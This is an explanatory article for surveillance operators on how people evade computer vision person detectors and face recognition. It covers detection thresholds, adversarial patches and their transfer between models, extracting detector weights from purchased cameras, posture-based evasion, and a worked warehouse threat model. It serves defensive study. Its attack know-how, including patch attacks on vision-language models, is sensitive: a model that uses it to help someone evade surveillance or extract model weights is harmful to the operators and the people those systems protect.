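# Evasion of computer vision surveillance by people who know how it works, and how to defend against it

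## How an automated surveillance system turns video into an alert

Automated video surveillance uses trained computer vision models to find, follow and sometimes identify people and vehicles in camera footage. Operators use it mainly because they have more video than their staff can watch. The French railway company SNCF has about 70,000 security cameras and a few dozen people to watch the footage, according to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official review of a French trial of such software. In that trial, the software only pointed staff to a scene, and the staff decided what to do.

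An evader is anyone who tries, for any reason, to keep the system from detecting, tracking or identifying them. Evasion succeeds when the software misses a person whom a human would see in the same picture. This section follows one person from the lens to the alert to show how that can happen.

### From light to pixels

When a woman walks past a camera in a station hall, light from her coat passes through the lens and reaches a sensor, which turns it into an electrical signal with some random noise. The camera processes this signal into an ordinary picture. *ISPCloak* (2026) lists the usual steps: black level compensation (subtracting the signal the sensor gives in darkness), white balance, demosaicing (working out the full colour of each pixel when the sensor recorded only one colour there), colour space conversion and gamma correction (adjusting the brightness values).

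In many cameras these steps run on the manufacturer's own hardware, and the user does not know how that hardware behaves (*All You Need is RAW*, 2021). The same coat can therefore produce different pixel values on two makes of camera, which makes it harder to evade detection with an exact printed pattern. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, explains that the camera's optics and processing distort such a pattern and weaken its effect, as do changes in distance, angle and light.

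The software usually shrinks each frame before passing it to the model. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested eleven current models and scaled every image to 640 × 640 pixels for the detectors. At that size, a distant person who was 30 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel-wide frame is only 10 pixels wide.

### What the detector puts out

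A detector is a model that draws boxes around objects in an image. It gives each box a class, such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score can be read as a probability only if the detector is calibrated. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) defines calibration to mean that, for example, 60% of all boxes with a score of 0.6 are correct. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, so a score of 0.6 may mean different things for different detectors.

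Detectors commonly propose several boxes for the same person, and a step called non-maximum suppression reduces them to one. *FeatureNMS* (2020) describes the classical procedure. The software sorts the boxes by score and keeps the highest. It then goes through the rest in order, keeping a box only if its overlap with every box already kept is below a limit, commonly 0.5. If the woman has three nearly identical boxes with scores of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.71, only the first is kept. Because the procedure treats two boxes with a large overlap as the same object, it can discard the box of a person walking close behind another, even when nobody is trying to evade detection.

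The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 when the boxes coincide and 0 when they do not touch. Researchers also use IoU to decide whether a detection counts, by comparing the detector's box with the true box in the test data. The usual limit is again 0.5, as *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) notes. Suppose the true box around the woman is 100 pixels wide and 200 high. A box of the same size that sits 20 pixels too far to the right shares 16,000 pixels with it, out of 24,000 that the two cover, so the IoU is 0.67 and the detection counts. At 40 pixels the figures are 12,000 and 28,000, so the IoU is 0.43 and the detection counts as a miss. More than half of that box is still on the woman, and a guard would find her at once, so a miss in a published test does not always mean that a guard would miss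 the person.

### Choosing a threshold

The threshold is the confidence score below which the system ignores a box. Say that four boxes remain in the frame after non-maximum suppression:

| Score | What is in the box | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | the woman, near the camera | kept | kept |
| 0.61 | a man half hidden by a pillar | kept | kept |
| 0.34 | a poster of a person | kept | ignored |
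| 0.28 | a person at the far end of the hall | kept | ignored |

At a threshold of 0.25, the system finds all three people but also reports the poster. Its recall (the share of real people it finds) is 3 out of 3, and its precision (the share of its boxes that are right) is 3 out of 4. At 0.5, it no longer reports the poster, so precision rises to 2 out of 2, but it also misses the distant person, so recall falls to 2 out of 3. No threshold gets all four right, because the poster scores higher than the distant person. A threshold of 0.3 would be the worst choice here, since the system would report the poster and miss the distant person.

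Some newer models have no threshold to set. A vision-language model takes a request in words, such as "locate the person", and writes out the coordinates of a box, usually without a score. Liang and colleagues attacked five small vision-language models with computed patterns. Two of them, Qwen3-VL-2B and LFM2.5-VL-3B, almost always returned a box, and when they failed the box was in the wrong place. These errors are awkward for an operator because the software that receives the boxes can't distinguish wrong ones from right ones. The number of failures also depends heavily on the IoU limit. Raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.9 increased Qwen3-VL-2B's failure rate from 20.1% to 95.6%, and every added failure was a box that the model had drawn, but not accurately enough to meet the higher limit.

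### From a box to a name

A tracker next links the woman's boxes from frame to frame into one path. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, distrust results from single images for this reason, because an evader who vanishes in one frame gains little if the system picks up the same path again in the next. Many systems do no further analysis and apply a simple rule, such as raising an alert when a person enters a closed area.

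Others try to establish who the person is. Face recognition has four steps:

1. *Detect.* A face detector finds the face in the picture.
2. *Align.* The software turns and scales the face so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions.
3. *Embed.* A neural network converts the aligned face into an embedding, the list of numbers by which the model represents a face.
4. *Match.* The system compares this embedding with those of the faces on a watchlist, and computes a similarity score for each pair.

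A failure at an early step ends the process, so a face that the first step misses never gets an embedding. Matching also depends on distance and focus. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), which sets the vocabulary for police in England and Wales, defines a "zone of recognition" in which the image is good enough for matching. This zone is generally smaller than the camera's field of view.

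The system sends an alert if a similarity score exceeds the match threshold. Some British police systems set the threshold at 0.6, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. This score is unrelated to a detector's confidence score. The size of the watchlist matters as much as the threshold. In National Physical Laboratory tests reported by Computer Weekly, one product set to 0.6 falsely matched one person in 6,000 against a list of 10,000 images, and one in 60,000 against a list of 1,000. Both rates equal one false match in 60 million comparisons. If an operator makes the list ten times longer, they should expect ten times as many false alerts, and will be tempted to raise the threshold to reduce them.

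A person carries out the last step. When British police use facial recognition, an officer compares the camera image with the watchlist image and decides whether they show the same person, according to the government guide *Police use of facial recognition*.

### Why nobody notices a miss

Police can count false alerts because an officer can compare the two pictures and see that they differ, and a stranger stopped because of one may complain. London's Metropolitan Police reported 10 people falsely flagged between September 2024 and September 2025, against 962 arrests, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts were true, or 99.5%.

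A wanted person who walks past without an alert leaves no such trace. The police software treats her like any other passerby, blurring her face and immediately deleting her biometric data. This protects the public's privacy but also destroys the evidence of a miss. The 99.5% is the share of alerts that were correct, so it would be the same whether the system had missed five wanted people or five hundred. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports that cameras in a trial at the Welsh port of Holyhead registered about 7,500 faces and produced no incorrect alerts, but that result doesn't measure misses either.

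To count misses, an operator has to know who walked past. The College of Policing describes putting police staff on a special "Blue Watchlist" and having them mix with the crowd. If ten of them pass the camera and the system flags nine, the true recognition rate is 90%. Unless some of the staff are told to try to evade the camera, the test measures only how often the system misses people who walk by normally. The Comité d'évaluation lists measuring false negatives among the difficulties of the French trial of software that looks for events rather than faces.

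Operators hear almost only about false alarms, so those who tune a system based on known errors will tend to raise the threshold, and each increase makes evasion easier.

### Two measures: average precision and attack success rate

Average precision (AP) summarises a detector's accuracy over all thresholds, and higher is better for the operator. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) describes how to calculate it by lowering the threshold step by step, computing precision and recall at each step, plotting precision against recall, and taking the area under the curve. In the station hall, the detector finds the first two people before any false alarm, at a precision of 1. It finds the third only after mistaking the poster for a person, at a precision of 3/4. Each person is a third of the total recall, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.92.

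Suppose the man by the pillar puts on a patterned jacket that lowers his score from 0.61 to 0.20. The woman still ranks first, at a precision of 1. The distant person ranks third, after the poster, at 2/3, and the man ranks last, at 3/4. AP falls only modestly, to 0.81, even though the system now misses the man at a threshold of 0.25 or 0.5. This is because AP still includes his detection at thresholds so low that no operator would use them.

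The attack success rate (ASR), the share of test images in which the detector misses the evader, is closer to what the operator cares about. Suppose testers photograph the man 200 times in his jacket, and in 140 pictures the detector draws no box on him with a score of at least 0.5. The ASR is then 70%. If 50 of those 140 pictures contain a good box with a score between 0.25 and 0.5, lowering the threshold to 0.25 cuts the ASR to 90 out of 200, or 45%.

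Published figures differ in this way. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) counts only boxes with a score above 0.5, and *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.6. Both require an IoU of at least 0.5. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) counts video frames, with a score threshold of 0.3 and a minimum IoU of 0.1. Under those rules even a weak, badly placed box counts as a detection, so an ASR of 70% is harder to achieve there than in the other two papers.

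An ASR should be compared with a baseline. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) reports an ASR of 86.38% for a computed pattern on simulated clothing, at the demanding threshold of 0.7. The detector already missed 4.65% with ordinary clothing and 38.19% with a random pattern, so a good part of the effect did not depend on computing the pattern.

### Adversarial examples and evasion

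An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong but a human still recognises it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter a network's answer, and found changes too small for the eye to notice. On handwritten digits, a network was still right 51% of the time when random noise made the images hardly readable. The computed changes were far weaker but reduced its accuracy to 0%. Many of the altered images also misled other networks, including some trained on different data.

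*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed an explanation for why tiny pixel changes can mislead a network. If a model's score is a weighted sum of all pixel values, an attacker can shift each value by a tiny amount ε in the direction that lowers the score. The score then falls by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. A colour image of 640 × 640 pixels has about 1.2 million values, so with ε = 0.007 and m = 0.001, the score falls by about 8.6, although no single pixel has visibly changed. Random noise does much less harm because its shifts mostly cancel out. Real networks are not weighted sums, but the paper argues that they behave enough like them for the same thing to happen. Theorists are still working on the question, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*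 (2026).

These early experiments altered the image file. A person in a station hall cannot do that and has to change what is in front of the camera, usually with something large enough for it to pick up. One common form is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make a model err. People nearby can see the patch and still notice its wearer, whom the model may fail to detect.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, separates attacks by when they happen. Evasion happens after training and changes only the model's input. Poisoning happens during training, when an attacker tampers with the data, the labels or the model itself. Evasion is the older concern, and researchers were describing it for spam filters in 2004. It also requires much less of the attacker, who needs no access to the operator's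 computers.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, first published 2013) pointed out in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* that an operator can undo an attack that only just gets under the threshold by lowering the threshold a little, so a careful attacker pushes the score down as far as it will go. The tests by Liang and colleagues include both kinds of attack. They pasted patches into images digitally, with full access to each model, and counted only pictures in which the detector still found the person behind a plain grey square of the same size. Against the detector GDINO-Tiny, the patch succeeded in 63.6% of these pictures at a threshold of 0.3, but in only 4.5% at 0.1. Against YOLO11s, it succeeded in 78.3% at a threshold of 0.5 and still in 67.2% at 0.1. Lowering the threshold would have largely protected GDINO-Tiny, though with more false alarms, but would have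 done little for YOLO11s.

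## Setting out who may evade the system and what they know

Liang and colleagues had full access to every model they attacked. Few people who walk past a camera have that access, so an operator applying such results to a real site first has to decide which evaders the site must withstand. A threat model puts that decision in writing by listing the likely evaders and what each one wants, knows, can do and can afford.

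*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) briefly describes an evader who wants a surveillance system's person detector to miss them. They wear a patch, because papers, phones and posters blend into everyday surroundings, and the camera may see it from many angles and distances. They know everything about one detector, but the patch should also work on detectors they have never seen. This description is enough for an experiment, but an operator also needs to write down how often the evader can try, what they can spend, and what happens after an alert.

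### Five levels of knowledge

| What the evader has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The general principle: software looks for people | Hiding the outline of the body, or staying far away or in the dark |
| A similar public model | Computing a pattern on that model and hoping it also works on the target |
| A chance to try things and watch the response | Improving a disguise or a pattern step by step |
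| The exact weights | Computing a pattern for the target itself and testing it in private |
| The weights and the defence | Computing a pattern that beats the defence too (an adaptive attack) |

Knowing the general principle of how a system works can be enough to evade it. That was all US Marines needed to get past a detector in a test by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Vassilev and colleagues describe similar cases outside surveillance in their terminology for NIST (2025). Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. The face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks or showing pictures of someone else.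 A threat model that starts with computed patterns may therefore leave out the evaders an operator is most likely to meet.

An evader who can watch the system respond can learn from each attempt, which researchers call a query. NIST distinguishes attacks that use the model's confidence scores from attacks that use only its final answer. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Someone attacking an online service can easily send that many image files, but an evader at a fence has to walk past the camera for each query and learns only whether a guard comes out.

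404 Media watched live video from AI cameras that their maker, Flock, had left exposed on the internet, and saw one camera zoom in on a man on rollerblades and follow him. An evader watching such a feed would know at once whether the camera had detected them. An evader could more easily buy the same camera. In *TP-Link Tapo C200* (2025), the security researcher evilsocket takes apart a consumer camera that cost less than 20 euros. If a camera notifies its owner whenever it detects a person, the owner can test disguises at home as often as they like.

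NIST sorts attackers into three groups by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may be able to query it. A gray-box attacker knows something in between, such as the architecture without the weights, or the weights without the training data. By these definitions, someone who has copied the weights from a camera but not the training data is a gray-box attacker. The missing training data hardly matters for evasion, since the weights are enough to compute a pattern that evades the system, and NIST's chapter on evasion calls an attack white-box when the attacker knows the architecture and the weights.

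Papers define grey-box and black-box attacks differently. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, call an attack grey-box when the attacker computes it on one model and uses it against another, while Bagley and colleagues call the same thing black-box. An operator reading a test report should therefore check what the testers knew. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical, and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test against the worst case.

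### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military ciphers in 1883, argued that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. He also said its users should be able to change the key whenever they liked, so an army that loses a cipher machine needs only a new key.

A deployed vision model has nothing that works like a key. Its weights come closest, but they make a poor key for several reasons.

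An evader does not need an exact copy of the model. A cipher key with one wrong digit is useless, but *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) points out that an approximate copy of a model can be good enough for computing adversarial examples.

Makers also tend to put the same weights in every unit they sell. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, studied this problem in mobile apps. Anyone who extracts the model from one copy of an app gets white-box access to the model on every other phone that runs it. In a first test on a small network, existing defences gave some protection against attackers who had not extracted the model. Against those who had, only retraining the model with different settings helped, and retraining takes considerable resources. Zhang and colleagues then built a tool that gives each user a differently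 scrambled version of the model, which comes close to giving each device its own key. It reduced the success rate of attacks from one copy to another by 49% on average.

Much of what an evader would need to know about the model may already be public. According to NIST, organisations increasingly take a model someone else trained and use it directly or adapt it with some of their own data. If a surveillance product is built on a public detector, anyone can download the weights it started from. An operator can ask the supplier whether their product was built this way.

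### Getting the weights out of a camera

If the detector runs inside the camera, its weights are stored there too, and an attacker could take the camera off a wall or buy one in a shop. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI in mobile devices, describes the easiest method of finding a model, which is to take the software apart and look for files with names typical of models. HiddenLayer, a security company, did much the same to attack the person detector in a consumer camera. Its researchers got into the camera's operating system and found data whose name suggested a person detection model.

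Some makers compile the model into a program, so there is no separate model file to copy. *NeuroScope*, by Wu, Zou and colleagues, presents a way to reconstruct the network from such a program by analysing it while it runs. Outsiders also examine professional equipment. Flock Safety (2025) responded to an independent researcher who had compiled security findings on its licence plate readers, compute box and Android apps.

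A maker can keep a model's weights in a protected part of the chip. *MirageNet* (2026), which proposes such protection, assumes that an attacker can then only send queries and train an imitation on the answers. Protecting only part of the model is riskier. *SoK* describes an attack on language models whose makers had disguised the weights outside the protected area. The attackers recovered the private weights by comparing the disguised weights with those of the public model.

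The remaining way to copy the model is to measure the chip from outside. A chip's power consumption depends slightly on the numbers it is processing, and attackers have long used this to recover cipher keys. Qaiss and colleagues simulated the same attack on neural networks under ideal conditions, with no measurement noise. They needed fewer than ten recordings to recover the key of AES, a standard cipher. Making a working copy of a simple eight-layer network took 5,000 recordings, and an 11-layer network took 20,000. For a 21-layer network, even 200,000 were not enough. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million. Power measurement is therefore not yet a practical way to copy a modern detector, but an evader who can read the model file does not need it.

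If a detector runs on a device that anyone can buy, its operator should assume that a determined evader has the model's weights. Keeping the details secret may still delay the evader, so secrecy can be part of operating policy, but the threat model should not rely on it.

### Transfer

Evaders who can't get the target model's weights can compute a pattern on their own model and use it against the target. A pattern transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was made for.

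The weighted-sum calculation from Goodfellow and colleagues, in which tiny pixel shifts lower a score by ε × m × n, gives a rough idea of why this works. The same shifts lower a second model's score where its weights have the same sign as the first model's, and raise it elsewhere. If the signs match for a share p of the values, and the weights are of similar size m, the second score falls by ε × m × n × (2p − 1). In the earlier example, the first score fell by 8.6. The second would fall by 1.7 if the signs matched for 60% of the values, and wouldn't fall at all if they matched for only 50%, as expected by chance.

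Models trained on the same task with similar pictures are likely to agree more often than chance, because they pick up the same regularities, some of which may mean nothing to a person. NIST cites work suggesting that models rely on features that don't match human perception, and several papers finding that separately trained models partly share the same boundaries between classes. How well an attack transfers also depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the attacker's own model is.

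Bagley and colleagues measured how well patches transfer between person detectors. They computed patches on YOLOv2, an older detector, and pasted them onto people in a standard set of test photographs. They then ran these photographs through seven detectors that they had not used to make the patches: five sizes of YOLOv5 (from n, the smallest, to x, the largest), Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR, which uses a transformer. The table gives the average precision (AP) for the patch that worked best against YOLOv2 and for a patch of random pixels.

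| Detector | AP, random patch | AP, computed patch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (source) | 92.2 | 16.3 | 75.9 |
| YOLOv5n | 91.9 | 33.9 | 58.0 |
| YOLOv5s | 93.8 | 44.2 | 49.6 |
| YOLOv5m | 96.7 | 66.5 | 30.2 |
| YOLOv5l | 86.5 | 69.1 | 17.3 |
| YOLOv5x | 88.4 | 77.8 | 10.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.5 | 71.1 | 23.4 |
| DETR | 77.7 | 50.6 | 27.1 |

Without a patch, every detector has an AP of 100, because the test counts each detector's own detections on the clean pictures as correct. The figures therefore measure how much a patch changes a detector's output, but they can't be used to judge which detector is best at finding people.

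The patch transferred well to the small YOLOv5 models and poorly to the large ones. On YOLOv5x, it lowered AP by only about 11 points more than random pixels did. Random pixels alone caused almost half of DETR's loss, so its figure of 50.6 overstates how vulnerable it is to the patch. A second patch was slightly weaker on YOLOv2 but lowered AP more than the first on six of the seven unseen detectors, so an evader can't choose the best pattern for an unknown target just by testing on their own model.

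All of these results came from image files. Bagley and colleagues also showed their patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures, at distances of 2 to 9 metres. The patches still had an effect on YOLOv2, but the results on the unseen detectors were "not good enough to be reported". So if an evader has only a similar public model, their patch loses effectiveness both when it is used against a different model and when it is viewed through a camera.

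Better attack methods can reduce the first loss. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks that alter the whole image file, which a person in front of a camera cannot do. An older attack designed to make objects vanish reduced mAP, the average of AP over all object classes, from 78.7 to 17.2 on one implementation of the detector YOLOv3, but only from 75.8 to 66.9 on another. A newer attack called OSFD, also computed on YOLOv3, cut mAP by 91% on that detector and by 84% on YOLOX, a more modern relative. New weights would have prevented most of the older attack's effect but very little of the newer one's, so retraining is an uncertain substitute for changing a key.

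DINO, a recent transformer-based detector, was the hardest target. OSFD cut its mAP by 27% when the attack was computed on YOLOv3, and by 40% when it was computed on a model with a backbone (the part of a detector that extracts features from the image) similar to DINO's. Even knowing only what kind of network the operator uses therefore helps an evader.

### What evaders want and what limits them

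The most obvious goal is to avoid detection. An evader who doesn't mind being detected as a person may only want to avoid identification, which they can do by keeping the system from matching them to their watchlist picture. Another may want to be mistaken for a particular person, which Guesmi and colleagues call a targeted attack. Others may want to disrupt tracking, so that the system treats one person as two or swaps their identity with a passerby's.

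An evader can also flood the operator with false alarms until the staff stop looking. Winter and colleagues describe attacks on non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes. One shrinks the boxes until they no longer overlap, so the software keeps them all. Another, PhantomSponges, adds detections of objects that don't exist, leaves the real detections mostly intact, and slows the system down. It cut YOLOv3's mAP by only 16%. An operator who tests only mAP would consider the attack mild, although it could make the alerts useless. The threat model therefore has to state the evader's goal before anyone chooses a metric.

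Cost does little to limit who can evade the system. The camera may be cheap, and so is the computing. The attacks that Winter and colleagues timed took between 17 and 84 seconds per image on a single graphics card. A pattern that has to work from many angles takes more computing, but the cost is unlikely to stop an organised group.

Evaders have more reason to avoid looking conspicuous where people are watching. A large printed pattern may fool the detector but attract a guard, while at an unstaffed site at night nobody is there to notice it. The number of attempts is often the tightest limit, because a burglar detected on the first may not get a second. But evaders, unlike the operator, know when they have walked past unnoticed.

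### Four dimensions of a surveillance attack

In their April 2026 survey, Dela Cruz and colleagues sort attacks along four dimensions that help complete a threat model.

*Persistence* concerns whether a system processes each frame separately or collects evidence over many frames. An attack that leaves every bounding box in place may still cause a tracker to assign the wrong identities to people.

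*Sensor* is the kind of camera, which may be colour, thermal, or both together. A printed pattern that works against a colour camera may not work against a thermal camera, which records heat.

The *physical carrier* is the object that delivers the attack, such as a printed patch, a whole garment, or a heated or infrared-emitting element. The newest carriers include clothing that the wearer can activate with heat. Such clothing may look harmless to a guard at the gate and start working later, so testing it only in its inactive state would miss the danger.

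The *objective* is the failure the attack causes in the whole system: a missed person, ghost objects, a switched identity, or evasion of colour and thermal cameras at once.

The survey finds that research has moved along these dimensions, from single colour images towards tracking, paired sensors and wearable attacks. The four dimensions do not cover what the evader knows, so an operator has to combine them with the levels of knowledge.

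### A threat model for a warehouse perimeter

Imagine a warehouse inside a 400-metre fence. Twelve colour cameras watch the fence, and two thermal cameras watch the loading yard. The colour cameras all run the same person detector on their own chips, and anyone can buy one of these cameras for 300 euros. The thermal cameras send their video to a server in the building, which runs a separate detector. Between 22:00 and 06:00, the system alerts the only guard if either detector finds a person inside the fence with a score of at least 0.5 in any frame. The guard looks at the picture and decides whether to go out.

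| | Passing thief | Former employee | Organised gang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get in undetected | Get in undetected, or make the guard ignore alerts | Get in undetected and load a van |
| Knowledge | The general principle | The general principle, the camera positions, and what used to cause false alarms | The weights of the colour detector and any defence built into the camera |
| Tries | One | A few, watching whether the guard comes | Unlimited on their own camera, few on site |
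| Money | Almost none | Up to 100 euros | Several thousand euros |
| Conspicuousness | Must look ordinary on the street | Same, and the guard may recognise them | Must look ordinary until they reach the fence |
| Persistence | Must avoid detection in every frame | Same, unless the guard has stopped responding | Must avoid detection in every frame, for as long as loading takes |
| Sensor | Colour | Colour, since they know how to avoid the yard | Colour and thermal |
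| Carrier | Dark clothes or something to hide behind | Objects that the guard is used to seeing | Printed clothing, perhaps with something against the thermal cameras |
| Objective | Missed person | Missed person or false alarms | Missed person on both sensors |
| Test | Staff try simple disguises at night | Staff cause false alarms for a week, and the manager records how often the guard responds | A laboratory attacks the detector with full access to it |

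The operator should also write down what the threat model leaves out, which here includes cutting the power, bribing the guard and breaking into the network. NIST leaves attacks on the platform that runs a model to conventional cybersecurity, and this site needs a separate plan for them.

The table shows where money would help. The thief and the former employee can do nothing with the weights, so the first two tests need little more than staff time and should come first. The gang's advantage comes largely from a purchasing decision. If the colour detector also ran on the server, and the supplier didn't sell that software to just anyone, the gang could no longer get the weights by buying a camera and would have to rely on a public model and a few tries at the fence. In the digital test by Bagley and colleagues, AP was 16 on the source model and 34 to 78 on the others. Even at the higher figures,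 the warehouse's detector would still miss some people, but the thermal cameras in the yard give it a second chance to catch them.

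## Evasion by people who know only the general principle

The passing thief at the warehouse knows only that software is used to detect people. That can be enough to evade it, because a detector learns what people look like from a particular collection of pictures. Someone who can guess roughly what those pictures show can try to look different from the people in them.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

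The best-known case comes from *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), a book about AI and military power by former Pentagon policy analyst Paul Scharre. DARPA's Squad X programme was developing a system to warn infantry squads of approaching people. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day they played a game against it. The robot carrying the system stood in the middle of a traffic circle, and any Marine who touched it undetected won, according to Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023).

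Eight Marines tried to approach a computer vision system undetected, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two crept up under a cardboard box, and Phil Root, the DARPA official who told Scharre the story, could hear them giggling the whole way. Another stripped a fir tree and walked behind the branches. The accounts don't include the other three Marines' methods.

They also leave out the model, the threshold, how often each Marine tried, how many false alarms the system gave, and when the test took place. It is unclear which sensors the system used. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes an experiment in the same programme that combined cameras with ground radar, but does not mention the Marines' game. A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider, without giving figures, that the game appeared to have been an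 early prototype test, and that detection in the next experiment "exceeded expectations" in a much harder setting.

The most serious omission is a control, since no account mentions a Marine who simply walked up to the robot on the seventh day. Bad luck probably doesn't explain the result, because a detector that missed ordinary walkers half the time would miss eight in a row only once in 256 games. But a technical fault, or a threshold so high that the system detected no one, would have produced the same score. Even if the system worked, eight misses in eight independent tries are compatible with a true miss rate as low as 69%, because 0.69⁸ is about 0.05. The estimate is weaker still because the two men in the box count as one try.

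The story suggests that people without any computing skill can probably get past a narrowly trained detector, and may need only a day to work out how. It includes no miss rate that an operator could apply to another system. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023.

### Why the detector ignores what it has not seen

PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023) quotes the book's explanation that the system had learned to detect humans walking, and the Marines did something else. To illustrate, suppose a toy detector has learned three weighted cues. It adds the weights of the cues it finds, subtracts 4 to get s, and calculates its confidence score as 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

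| Cue | Weight | Walking | Somersaulting | Under a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline taller than it is wide | 3 | yes | no | no |
| Head above shoulders | 2 | yes | no | no |
| Legs | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Total minus 4 | | 3 | −2 | −4 |
| Confidence score | | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Real detectors have far more features, and most have no name, but the principle is the same. Training strengthens whatever separates people from background in the training pictures. If everyone in those pictures is upright, an upright outline is an excellent cue, and nothing pushes the detector to learn what a walking man and a rolling man have in common.

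The low scores in the last two columns also show why the system raises no alarm. A guard who saw something odd rolling across a traffic circle would look again, but the toy detector has no output for "odd". It gives anything that lacks the cues for a person the same low score as an empty road. Scharre calls this distributional shift, where a model trained on one kind of data is used on another.

The three disguises worked in different ways. The somersaulting men were in full view, and better training could have enabled the detector to recognise them. The man with the fir tree covered some of the cues for a person and added cues for a plant. The men in the box were completely hidden, so a person detector that reports no person in a single picture of the box has arguably made no mistake. Only the box's movement revealed them, and a detector that treats every frame separately cannot detect movement.

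Researchers have found the same weakness in pose estimation, which locates a person's joints in a picture. *OpenPose* (2018), which presents a widely used pose estimation program, reports that the program usually fails on people who are upside down or in unusual poses. *Dual networks based 3D Multi-Person Pose Estimation from Monocular Video* (2022) attributes similar failures to training data with few extreme poses.

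### Posture and hidden legs in current detectors

Recent detectors were trained on much more than six days of walking, but posture still affects them. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula, 2026) tested this for robots that work on solar construction sites, where people often kneel or bend. The researchers further trained YOLO11s, a small detector from 2024, on 200 construction photographs. Then they rendered 200 artificial scenes with the same people in the same places, first standing and then in poses taken from real images of workers. The detector found 54.6% of the standing figures and about 17 percentage points fewer of the posed ones.

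A kneeling person is also shorter in the picture, so size alone might explain the drop. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by comparing 130 figures, all separate from one another, at equal height. The gap for this group was originally 29 points. It was still 18 points when they shrank the standing figures and 25 points when they enlarged the posed ones. OWLv2, a detector that searches for whatever object a word names, also did worse on the posed figures, by about 15 points across all the scenes, but its result for the smaller group was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

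These results come from simulations with a detector that also missed almost half of the standing figures, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a real site. The same test also gives a reason not to read too much into posture. When the researchers replaced one set of standing digital people with another, recall rose by about 17 points, which was as large an effect as changing the figures' posture.

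Tests on real photographs gave similar results. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed from cars in 31 European cities. At a threshold of 0.25, the average miss rate was 21 percentage points higher for people with a hidden hip, knee or ankle than for people with that joint in view. A hidden arm or shoulder joint added 12 points, and a hidden eye, ear or nose added about 5. The miss rate was also 7 points higher for people standing with their legs together, and it was higher for people side-on to the camera.

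Someone whose ankles are behind a car usually has other parts hidden as well, so hidden ankles alone don't account for the 21 points. An evader can still use the finding by walking behind a low wall or a row of parked cars. A guard would easily recognise the head and shoulders moving above the wall or cars.

The effect of a hidden body part depends heavily on the detector. A hidden left ankle raised the miss rate of YOLOv12-S, a general-purpose detector from 2025, by 33 percentage points. The increase was 6 points for Cascade R-CNN, an older design trained specifically to detect pedestrians.

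### Texture, shape and surroundings

An evader needs no help to think of changing posture or hiding limbs. It is harder to guess which details inside the body's outline a detector relies on, and researchers disagree about this even for simpler models.

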